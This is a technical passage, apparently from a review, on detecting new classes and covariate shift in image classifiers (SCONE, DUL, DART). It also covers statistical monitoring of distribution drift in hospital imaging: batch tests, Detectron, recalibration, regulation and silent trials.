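A model in use receives new images every day, and these can include the outside examples that a detector needs to learn from. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) uses these unlabelled images to train one network both to classify known classes whose appearance has changed and to flag new classes. Like the full-spectrum benchmarks, it assumes that a covariate-shifted image should get a label, so its experiments can't show whether rejecting such images would be better. They can still show whether one network is able to do both jobs, which the argument about invariant outputs gave some reason to doubt.

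### Learning from unlabelled images

Bai and colleagues call their method SCONE. It models the images that arrive in use as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{cov}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{new}}$$

For a chest X-ray model, $P_{\text{in}}$ would cover ordinary images from the familiar machine, $P_{\text{cov}}$ known diseases on a different machine, and $P_{\text{new}}$ diseases for which the model has no label. The network receives no labels showing which group each image belongs to.

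SCONE builds on WOODS, a method that Katz-Samuels and colleagues published in 2022 for mixtures without covariate shift. Both flag an image if its energy score $E(x)$ is above zero, which happens only when the network's outputs are low for every class. WOODS trains the network to flag as much of the mixture as possible while flagging only a small share of the labelled training images, here 5%, and still classifying them well. If the mixture contains only familiar images and new classes, this works without labels for the mixture. The familiar images look like the labelled ones, which the network has to accept, so it can flag more of the mixture only by flagging new classes.

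This scheme fails on covariate-shifted images because no constraint applies to them. Training rewards the network for flagging them too, which it does by lowering its outputs for every class. The outputs then become more alike, so the network also misclassifies more of these images.

Bai and colleagues' remedy is a margin $\eta$, which is a negative number. With $\tilde{x}_i$ for the $m$ images from the mixture and $x_j$ for the $n$ labelled images, SCONE solves

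$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[E(\tilde{x}_i) \le 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[E(x_j) \ge \eta] \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x_j) \ne y_j] \le \tau$$

WOODS is the case $\eta = 0$. With $\eta = -10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, 95% of the labelled images must have an energy below $-10$ instead of below zero. The objective still rewards the network for flagging a shifted image. But a network can't easily give an energy of $-10$ to one photograph and a positive energy to a slightly noisier copy, so shifted images tend to get low energies too. Images from new classes resemble the labelled images less, so their energies can stay above zero.

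Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the two outputs, so that its sign gives the prediction, and set the outputs themselves to $g/2$ and $-g/2$. An energy below $\eta$ then implies $|g(x)| > -2\eta - 2\log 2$. Suppose also that the features of every shifted image lie within a distance $\delta$ of those of a training image with the same label, and that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Moving from the training image to the shifted one changes $g$ by less than $L\delta$, so the prediction stays correct if

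$$\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}L\delta$$

If $L\delta = 6$, the margin has to be below about $-3.7$. With $\eta = -4$, every training image has $|g|$ of at least 6.6, so every shifted image stays on the correct side by at least 0.6.

The proof holds only if $L$ stays fixed as $\eta$ falls. A network could also meet a stricter margin by multiplying all its outputs by the same number, but this would raise $L$ in proportion and add no protection. Bai and colleagues add that the detector accepts the shifted images, which is true only because the detector in this setting accepts every image, including those of new classes. With outputs of $g/2$ and $-g/2$, the energy can never exceed $-\log 2$. The proof therefore supports what SCONE does for classification but provides no evidence about detection.

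### What the margin gains and costs

The main experiment uses CIFAR-10. The mixture contains 40% ordinary photographs, 50% photographs of known classes with added noise, and 10% images of new classes. The table shows results with two sources of new classes, house numbers and pictures of scenes. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of ordinary photographs.

| Training | House numbers: accuracy on noisy photographs | House numbers: FPR95 | Scenes: accuracy on noisy photographs | Scenes: FPR95 |
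|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with energy score | 75.05% | 35.59% | 75.05% | 40.14% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 2.11% | 54.58% | 30.48% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 10.86% | 85.21% | 37.56% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs is between 94.6% and 94.9% in every row.

WOODS is the best detector, but on noisy photographs it is about 22 points less accurate than a network with ordinary training. By the referral rule used for Camelyon17, referring all of these photographs is better than accepting all the predictions if an error is worse than a referral by more than a certain factor. That factor is 4 with ordinary training, 2.1 with WOODS and 6.5 with SCONE. So training for detection alone creates many of the errors that would justify rejecting the noisy photographs. Someone who tested only the WOODS network might conclude that these photographs are too noisy to classify, although a network with ordinary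 training classifies three quarters of them correctly.

Bai and colleagues do not report how many noisy photographs each detector flags, but this can be estimated from the share of the whole mixture that it flags. They choose $\eta$ by lowering it until this share drops sharply. In the test with house numbers, the share is 58.49% without a margin and 17.30% at $\eta = -10$. If the detector flags all the new classes and 5% of the ordinary photographs in both cases, it flags about 93% of the noisy photographs without a margin and 11% with one. The 11% would be higher if SCONE missed some of the new classes. By this estimate, adding the margin changes the detector from rejecting most photographs with covariate shift to accepting most of them.

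The margin made little difference when the mixture contained no shifted images: WOODS and SCONE both classified about 76.5% of noisy photographs correctly. As the share of shifted images rose to 90%, WOODS's accuracy fell to 52.84% and SCONE's rose to 86.18%. The proof does not explain this result because it does not use the mixture.

The benefit also depends on the kind of shift. With frosted-glass blur, SCONE raised accuracy from WOODS's 38.22% to 69.32%. With brighter images and with defocus blur, both methods were about 95% accurate, so there was almost nothing to gain. With defocus blur, the margin also made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 0.88% to 11.19%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SCONE averaged 86.4%, against 85.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for CORAL. If a new scanner mainly changes brightness, contrast or texture, these results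 may be a better guide than those for heavy noise.

Bai and colleagues say that SCONE outperforms detectors added after ordinary training. This is true on house numbers, where the Mahalanobis detector has an FPR95 of 12.89%, but not on textures, where Mahalanobis has 15.00% and SCONE 37.15%. SCONE also has an advantage in these comparisons because its mixture includes unlabelled images from the same collections as the test images.

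### The sensitive-robust dilemma

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask why training for detection harms accuracy under covariate shift. They study methods that train on auxiliary outliers, a separate set of images from other classes. One such method, outlier exposure, reduced accuracy on shifted images in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is a theorem that they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. For a classifier $f$ with $K$ classes,

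$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{cov}}}[\text{cross-entropy of } f] \;\ge\; C - \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{new}}}\sqrt{2\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f) - \log K)} \;-\; 2\,d_{\mathcal{F}}(P_{\text{cov}}, P_{\text{new}})$$

The left side is the classifier's average loss on shifted images of known classes. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the detection loss on new classes, and it reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives all labels equal probability. The closer the network comes to equal probabilities on new classes, the smaller the square root and the higher the minimum loss on shifted images.

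The last term measures how differently networks can behave on shifted images and on new classes. Two networks disagree to the extent that their predicted probabilities differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the largest amount by which any two networks in $\mathcal{F}$, the family of networks that training could produce, can disagree more on shifted images than on new classes. If it is small, a network that is uncertain about new classes must also be uncertain about shifted images, and its near-uniform predictions have a high loss on shifted images whose true label is clear.

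The theorem does not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, Zhang and colleagues' proof gives a $C$ of at most 0.8. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the bound is informative only if $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is below 0.4, even when predictions on new classes are perfectly uniform. Suppose the family includes a network that does both jobs perfectly and another that gives all labels equal probability on every image. The two networks make the same predictions on new classes and differ by 0.9 on shifted images, so $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is at least 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore can't rule out a perfect network, and its bound is informative only for families that don't contain one.

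Zhang and colleagues argue that $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ should be limited in practice because some new classes look very much like known ones. They illustrate this with similar photographs but do not estimate $d_{\mathcal{F}}$. Their argument is plausible for the hardest images but weaker for an ordinary test, which mixes easy and hard ones.

The bound is also on loss, and a network can have a high loss but perfect accuracy. For example, a network that always gives the correct class a probability of 19% and each of nine others 9% classifies every image correctly, but its cross-entropy is about 1.66, twice the highest value that the bound can take. The network would lose confidence, however, and a hospital that refers images with low confidence would then refer too many.

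The theorem covers detectors based on MSP. For energy detectors, Zhang and colleagues argue less formally that raising an image's energy mostly lowers the network's largest output, which makes the outputs more equal. To check this, they measured the entropy of the predictions on shifted CIFAR-10 images. It rose from 0.11 to 1.05 after training with one collection of outliers, but only to 0.14 with another, so the effect depends heavily on the choice of outliers. They say their analysis does not directly apply to detectors with a separate output for unfamiliar images.

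The experiments suggest that a developer can improve detection somewhat without increasing errors on noisy images. When Zhang and colleagues gave energy training a weight of 0.0001, FPR95 fell from 20.57% to 14.69% and the error rate on noisy images stayed at about 9.5%. At a weight of 0.1, FPR95 fell to 6.11%, but the error rate rose to 24.38%.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) as a remedy. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, whereas the DUL network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets, defined by one positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. The final probability of class $k$ is its share of the total, $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$, and a larger total means that the possible sets lie closer together. With three classes, the values (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give the first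 class a probability of 90%, but the second distribution is more spread out.

This spread is called distributional uncertainty, and DUL uses it as the detection score. Starting from an ordinary trained classifier, it minimises

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\,\max(0,\, h_0 + m - h) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The last two terms apply to the auxiliary outliers. The second pushes their distributional uncertainty $h$ at least $m$ above $h_0$, its value before this training. The third penalises any change from the original class probabilities $p_0$ to the new ones $p$. The network thus learns to mark outliers as unfamiliar without producing the more uniform class probabilities that caused the dilemma.

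The table shows accuracy on noisy images of known classes and FPR95 averaged over several sets of new classes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10: noisy accuracy | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | ImageNet-200: noisy accuracy | ImageNet-200: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 87.35% | 41.96% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.57% | 6.63% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
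| Energy training | 79.03% | 3.61% | 73.31% | 59.73% |
| SCONE | 78.80% | 7.02% | 74.91% | 52.52% |
| DUL | 88.01% | 5.89% | 75.59% | 49.14% |

On CIFAR-10, DUL detects new classes nearly as well as the best competing method and keeps the accuracy of ordinary training. This is good evidence that the conflict comes from how earlier methods trained the network rather than from the two tasks themselves. On ImageNet-200, there is hardly any conflict to resolve, since the largest loss of accuracy is 1.5 points. Every method still misses about half of the new-class images there.

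The SCONE row shows the method trained without the covariate-shifted images that Bai and colleagues designed it to use, because Zhang and colleagues assumed none were available. Without those images, SCONE had no advantage over WOODS in Bai and colleagues' own results.

DUL preserves robustness but does not improve it. Across 15 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10, its average error rate is 23.71%, against 23.64% for ordinary training. Its detection score still responds to covariate shift. When Zhang and colleagues added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, the measure of distributional uncertainty rose from $-21.23$ to $-14.58$, where higher values mean more uncertainty. Without DUL, it rose only somewhat more, from $-21.33$ to $-12.85$. The detector might therefore flag a noisy image that the classifier labels correctly.

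Neither DUL's results nor SCONE's show how often this happens, because accuracy on shifted images is calculated over all of them, including those the detector would have rejected. A radiology department would want to know what share of the new hospital's images the system both accepts and classifies correctly.

### Data that change while the model is in use

SCONE learns from one fixed mixture, but a hospital's images change over the years. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends SCONE to a series of time steps. At each step it calculates average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's error rate as the share of images on which its confidence is below a chosen threshold. It then adds a penalty if confidence on familiar images has fallen since the previous step or confidence on covariate-shifted images has risen. The rest of the training follows SCONE.

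On CLEAR and YearBook, two collections that evolve over time, they report higher accuracy on corrupted images and more reliable detection than SCONE. The two methods were comparable on a sequence of unrelated datasets, as one would expect, because the new method relies on each step resembling the last. A hospital that replaces its scanner overnight may be closer to the unrelated datasets.

Stable confidence doesn't guarantee stable accuracy either, since a network can be equally confident every year while making more mistakes. The penalty also requires somebody to sort the incoming images first, because it treats familiar and covariate-shifted images as separate groups and leaves out new classes. SCONE's main advantage was that it didn't need this sorting.

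*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* adapts only the detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. Its method, DART, processes images in batches, without labels or training data. It assumes that the known and new classes in a batch have undergone the same change, as when fog covers both cars and deer. Fog may shift the features of both groups, but the groups can remain separate. DART therefore tracks two points in feature space as they move, the average for known-class images and the average for new-class images.

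For the first batch, DART uses MSP to divide the images into two provisional groups and averages the features of each. For every later image, it measures the distance $d_I$ to the "known" point and $d_O$ to the "new" point, and calculates

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

An image at a distance of 2 from the known point and 6 from the new one scores 0.75, and a low score suggests a new class. DART divides each batch again by these scores, discards outliers, and moves both points part of the way towards the new group averages. It also averages scores from several layers of the network, because noise makes known and new classes harder to tell apart mostly in late layers, while defocus blur does so mostly in early ones. If the first division got the two groups the wrong way round, the points could stay reversed, so DART regularly compares them with a fresh division based on MSP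 and swaps them if necessary.

In tests on ImageNet with 15 kinds of severe corruption, DART's AUROC was at least 9.04 points higher than the established detectors', and its FPR95 was 40.15 points lower. On clean images the improvements were 5.10 and 19.06 points. Detectors that rely on statistics from the training data fell to an AUROC of about 50% under corruption. Unlike the tests of SCONE and DUL, these directly penalise a detector for confusing shifted images of known classes with new classes. Both groups have the same corruption, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising it.

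The main tests use batches in which exactly half of the images come from new classes. If 0.5% of a hospital's X-rays showed a disease that the model had no label for, a batch of 200 would contain one such image on average and often none. DART would still divide the batch in two. If the batch came from two scanners, the clearest division might be between the scanners, and DART could treat one scanner's images as a new class.

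### Would a hospital have the right data?

The experiments in the four papers use photographs, digits and drawings, and most of the covariate shifts are artificial corruptions. None of the papers lists medical images among its test data.

SCONE's data requirements suit a hospital fairly well, at least for generalisation. A radiology department stores the images it takes, so it already has unlabelled examples from its own scanner, though whoever retrains the model still needs permission to use them. At a new hospital, nearly all images would be covariate-shifted. In the closest experiment by Bai and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 mixture contained 90% noisy photographs, 10% house numbers and no ordinary photographs. SCONE classified 86.18% of the noisy photographs correctly and had an FPR95 of 13.68%.

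The same archive would be much less useful for learning to detect new diseases. If they appeared in 0.5% of X-rays, 10,000 X-rays would include only 50 examples, and flagging all of them would improve SCONE's objective by half a percentage point. The next unfamiliar disease may also be missing from the archive. Bai and colleagues mostly test on the same kinds of new-class images that they put in the mixture. Zhang and colleagues use a harder test, in which the auxiliary outliers and the new classes do not overlap.

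A developer could collect outliers for DUL from public medical datasets instead of waiting for rare cases at one hospital. But if the outliers came from different machines than the training images, the network could satisfy the detection term by recognising the machine. It would then flag known diseases at other hospitals, much as the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector responded to slide scanners in OpenMIBOOD. Outliers for a chest X-ray model should therefore include images of other diseases taken on the same machines as the training images.

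A hospital that retrains a model on unlabelled images still needs some labelled ones to check the new model's error rate. It could also use some of those labelled images for ordinary training, as Koh and colleagues did with one Camelyon17 slide. The tests of SCONE and DUL do not include that alternative. A fair comparison would hold out at least one disease and report three figures for the new hospital: accuracy on known diseases, the share of images of known diseases that the detector flags, and the share of images of the held-out disease that it flags.

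## Monitoring a hospital's image stream

When a hospital replaces its X-ray machine while a classifier is in use, nearly every later image is covariate-shifted. A detector that examines images one at a time might flag most of them, or so few that nobody notices the change. The hospital can also compare a batch of recent images with the images the developer used to validate the model. If the two sets differ, staff can check the model on a labelled sample, adjust its threshold, or retrain it instead of rejecting images.

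### Why a weak detector can reveal a new scanner

A detector that is nearly useless for single images can be good enough for a batch. Suppose its AUROC for separating the new scanner's images from the old one's is 60%, about what the second-best detector achieved on OpenMIBOOD's slide scanners. If the scores from both scanners follow normal distributions with the same variance, and their means differ by $d$ standard deviations, then

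$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An AUROC of 60% gives $d \approx 0.36$. A threshold that flags 5% of the old scanner's images lies 1.64 standard deviations above their mean but only 1.29 above the new scanner's mean, so it flags just 10% of the new images.

An average over many images varies much less than a single score. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the hospital needs

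$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{d^2} \approx 164$$

images from each scanner. A t-test needs about 165, because it also has to estimate the variance. If the hospital has 2,000 images from the old scanner on file, about 85 new ones are enough.

This works much less well when only some of the images have changed. If the new scanner supplies one image in ten, the overall mean moves by only 0.036 standard deviations, and the test needs about 100 times as many images. Testing each scanner's images separately avoids the problem if the files record which scanner took them. For similar reasons, *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each hospital in a network and a way to combine their signals.

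A daily test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which plot a summary statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. With 100 images a day, the daily average score has a standard deviation of 0.1, in the same units as $d$. Limits set three standard deviations from the usual average would cause a false alarm about once a year, and would still have about a 72% chance of catching a complete change of scanner on its first day. These figures assume independent images, but mammograms of the same patient are correlated, so four of them provide less evidence than four from different patients.

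### Comparing whole batches

The example uses one score per image, but a change might affect many features at once. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several ways of detecting such changes. Each method reduces an image to a short list of numbers, then tests whether those numbers have the same distribution in both batches.

One version uses the classifier's probability for each class and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each class separately. If $F(z)$ is the share of a batch with a probability of at most $z$, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

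$$Z = \max_z \left|F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|$$

For example, if 70% of the old X-rays but only 50% of the new ones have a pneumonia probability below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.20. A classifier with ten classes needs ten tests. To limit false alarms, Rabanser and colleagues raise an alarm only if at least one test is significant at the 0.5% level, one tenth of the usual 5%.

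The alternative is to compare all the numbers together using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(a,b)$ measure how similar two images are. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}(\text{old},\text{old}) + \overline{k}(\text{new},\text{new}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{old},\text{new})$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs. The value is near zero if images are as similar across batches as within them. To judge whether it is unusually large, one can shuffle the images between the batches many times and recalculate it.

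In experiments with artificial changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10, the separate tests on classifier probabilities worked best overall. The table shows how often they detected a change.

| Type of change | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Affects 10% of images | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
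| Affects all images | 41% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Some changes that the tests detected were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but accuracy did not fall. The tests even detected a difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, where the sixes slant differently.

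Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. A person then labels the images this classifier scores as most likely to be new, and the hospital measures the diagnostic model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images was enough for a good estimate of accuracy. But the most distinctive images may also be the hardest to classify, so this sample could make the drop in accuracy look larger than it is.

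### Changes that do not reach the prediction

Classifier probabilities are poor at detecting a new medical scanner. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in mammograms from six machines. With 250 new examinations, tests on the classifier's outputs detected only 25% of these changes. MMD tests on image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights. The outputs were better than the features at detecting a change in disease prevalence. These results fit Li and colleagues' argument about invariance.

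One could conclude that hospitals should monitor features, but a change in features may have no effect on the diagnosis. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes deliberately. The last layer of a typical classifier calculates its outputs as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the list of features. If a change $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

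$$W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$$

and every prediction stays the same. An output equal to the first feature minus the second, for instance, doesn't change if both rise by 3. The chest X-ray classifiers in the study have 1,024 features and 18 outputs, so there are many such directions. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. A test on the features raised an alarm every time, and a test on the outputs never did.

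They also applied 30 visible changes, such as blur and brightness, to X-rays from the NIH collection. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To see which signals indicated harm, they measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. Estimates of this rise based on the shift in the average predicted probability had a mean error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average rise seen in training. Estimates based on the feature signals were no better than the baseline.

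When harm meant a loss of AUROC, however, the ranking reversed. A feature signal gave the best estimates, and the average probability did worse than the baseline. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration matters before it chooses what to monitor. The two main classifiers were weak, with average AUROCs of 73.3% and 71.4%, below the team's minimum of 75%. Two further classifiers that passed a separate quality check gave the same result for the changes that did not affect predictions.

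Stable outputs do not prove that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives a high cancer score to ten patients in every hundred on both the old scanner and the new one, but on the new scanner the high scores go to the wrong patients. The distribution of scores is identical, so no test on the outputs alone could detect the problem.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Training data from one hospital may not determine how to classify another hospital's images. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) base a test called Detectron on this. They look for classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with the deployed model on the new images.

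Let $f$ be the deployed model, $P$ the labelled training images and $Q$ the new, unlabelled ones. Detectron trains another classifier $g$ to minimise, apart from a constant factor,

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P} \ell(g(x),y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x\in Q} \tilde{\ell}(g(x),f(x))$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second rewards $g$ for disagreeing with $f$. With two classes, it treats the opposite of $f$'s answer as correct. Ginsberg and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/(|Q|+1)$, so with 20 new images, each has a weight of 1/21. If we just count images, contradicting $f$ on all 20 therefore matters less than getting one more training image right. If the new images closely resemble the old ones, $g$ can't easily contradict $f$ on them without making mistakes on the old data.

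Detectron trains up to five such classifiers, each on the new images where all the earlier ones still agree with $f$. The test statistic is the share of new images on which at least one classifier disagrees with $f$. Classifiers can disagree with $f$ even on images from the old source, so Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times on unseen images from that source. They raise an alarm if disagreement on the new images is higher than in 95% of those runs. A variant uses the entropy of the classifiers' combined predictions.

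The table shows how often each test detected the change of hospital in Camelyon17, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on classifier outputs | 16% | 38% | 87% |

Needing only ten images is a large practical advantage, but ten are not always enough. On CIFAR-10.1, a new and subtly different version of CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 35 to 37% with ten images and 83 to 92% with 50.

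A Detectron alarm means that classifiers that fit the old data can still disagree about the new images. $f$ may be right about those images and the classifiers that contradict it wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues recommend training $g$ with the same data augmentation as $f$, so that both ignore the same harmless changes. But accuracy fell substantially on all three of their datasets, so their main results show that the test catches harmful shifts but don't establish whether it ignores harmless ones. They also warn that the test can miss harmful shifts, depending on $f$'s model family. If a hospital stops using a model because of an alarm, its patients may receive worse care than patients elsewhere. The same objection applies to rejecting images one at a time.

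### Drift in medical images

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after it in a three-site Ontario hospital system. The average AUROC of a classifier for 14 findings stayed fairly stable through the first wave. An MMD test that combined image features with classifier outputs detected the change, though with a delay.

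Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but drift matters to a hospital mainly because it might affect performance. Still, a stable average is only partly reassuring, because it can hide a decline in performance on one finding. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from particular hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings changed more.

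In their simulations, the combined test's sensitivity depended on which group of patients increased. With batches of 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. With batches of 500, it did not detect even the largest simulated increase in male patients. A small radiology provider might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

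Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina and a classifier for diabetic eye disease to study changes that leave each image looking normal, such as a clinic receiving more patients from one group already in the training data. A per-image detector has no basis for flagging these photographs, but the classifier's overall performance can still change. Its sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

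The best of the three tests that Koch and colleagues tried trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart and checks whether it beats chance on unseen images. With 500 images from each source for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a shift towards lower image quality. It detected a change in the balance of men and women only 79% of the time, even with 30,000 training images. They also tried smaller test batches, but these don't remove the delay, because the classifier still needs training images from the new source.

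The quality shift was easy to detect but had little effect on the model's performance. Sensitivity was 67% on photographs rated excellent and 66% on those rated adequate, while specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears, was 99% and 97%. Performance differed much more between ethnic groups, and Koch and colleagues found that a shift towards the largest group was also the hardest to detect.

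A harmless change can still be worth investigating. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services uses to predict which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which staff traced to a new laboratory kit introduced in March. The test had little weight in the model, but a similar change in a more important input could have affected its predictions. The model doesn't use images, but a hospital can likewise upgrade a scanner without telling the people responsible for the software.

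### What to do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how staff will respond to an alarm, including what they will do immediately and how they will assess its impact. The right response depends on the cause. A rise in high pneumonia scores could mean that more patients have pneumonia, or that a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues propose a way to distinguish changes in prevalence from changes in the images themselves without using labels. They estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs and resample the old images to match it. If the features of the resampled and new images no longer differ, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed, and comparing the outputs again indicates whether prevalence changed too. They report that the method works on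 chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. However, a scanner that raises many scores could distort the prevalence estimate, so the method might wrongly indicate that both had changed.

If only the scanner has changed, recalibration may be enough. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, adjust the scores from a new scanner so that their distribution matches the old one:

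$$s' = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}(F_{\text{new}}(s))$$

Suppose a breast-screening model recalls women with a score above 0.30, which was the top 10% on the old scanner. Scores run higher on the new scanner, where the top 10% starts at 0.50. The method converts 0.50 to 0.30, so the model again recalls 10%. But if scores rise because more of the women have cancer, the method still brings recalls back to 10% and hides the increase. It therefore assumes that cancer prevalence is roughly the same among the women screened on each scanner.

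They tested the method on mammograms from three unfamiliar scanners. For a scanner in Hungary, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose from 0.295 to 0.651, so the average of sensitivity and specificity rose from about 65% to 83%, without new labels or retraining. For the other two scanners, the index hardly changed, but the method largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 examinations from a new scanner were enough for good results.

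The adjustment keeps patients in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC. It helps when a model still ranks patients well but its threshold is in the wrong place. On Camelyon17's fifth hospital, the index was already 0.859 before correction, equivalent to 93% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. The much less accurate WILDS baseline would have been a harder test.

Recalibration can't fix a change in the grading scale. No test on images alone can detect such a change, and Castro and colleagues say correcting it may require people to relabel some of the data.

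Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's performance before and after, the second test raises an alarm only if there is good evidence that

$$M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the largest loss that the hospital considers acceptable. This requires labels, but not always many. If accuracy was reliably 90% before the change and $\tau$ is zero, about 120 labelled images give a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. Sensitivity is harder to check. In a screening programme where 2% of women have cancer, finding 120 cancers takes about 6,000 women, and some diagnoses take months to confirm. An image test can tell the hospital when to begin collecting these labels.

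### What regulators ask for

Koch and colleagues explain that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and show that performance stays within the validated limits. For the United States, they point to guiding principles for machine learning and to predetermined change control plans for AI devices. Dolin and colleagues write that guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emphasises statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. They also cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools.

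These expectations concern performance, so a test that only detects changed images would not meet them on its own. Automatic recalibration modifies an approved device. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023) note that manufacturers would have to agree such changes with regulators and include human oversight.

### Patients whose images come first

A batch test can't protect the patients whose images it needs to detect a change. If a new scanner raises the error rate from 5% to 15%, the first 165 patients include 16 or 17 extra errors. Recalibration has a similar delay. In one simulation, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues fitted the correction each week to the previous two weeks of images. After a sudden software update, the first week's 250 patients therefore got a correction based entirely on images from the old software. A per-image detector can respond to the first patient, but one as weak as the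 detector in the example would catch only a few of the changed images.

Hospitals usually know when a new scanner will arrive, so they can avoid much of this delay by running the model on its images without showing clinicians the predictions. *The silent trial* describes such a test of a kidney-image model. Performance dropped sharply, and the team found that the new patients were younger, more of them had right-sided obstruction, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Adding age and side to the model improved its AUROC only slightly.
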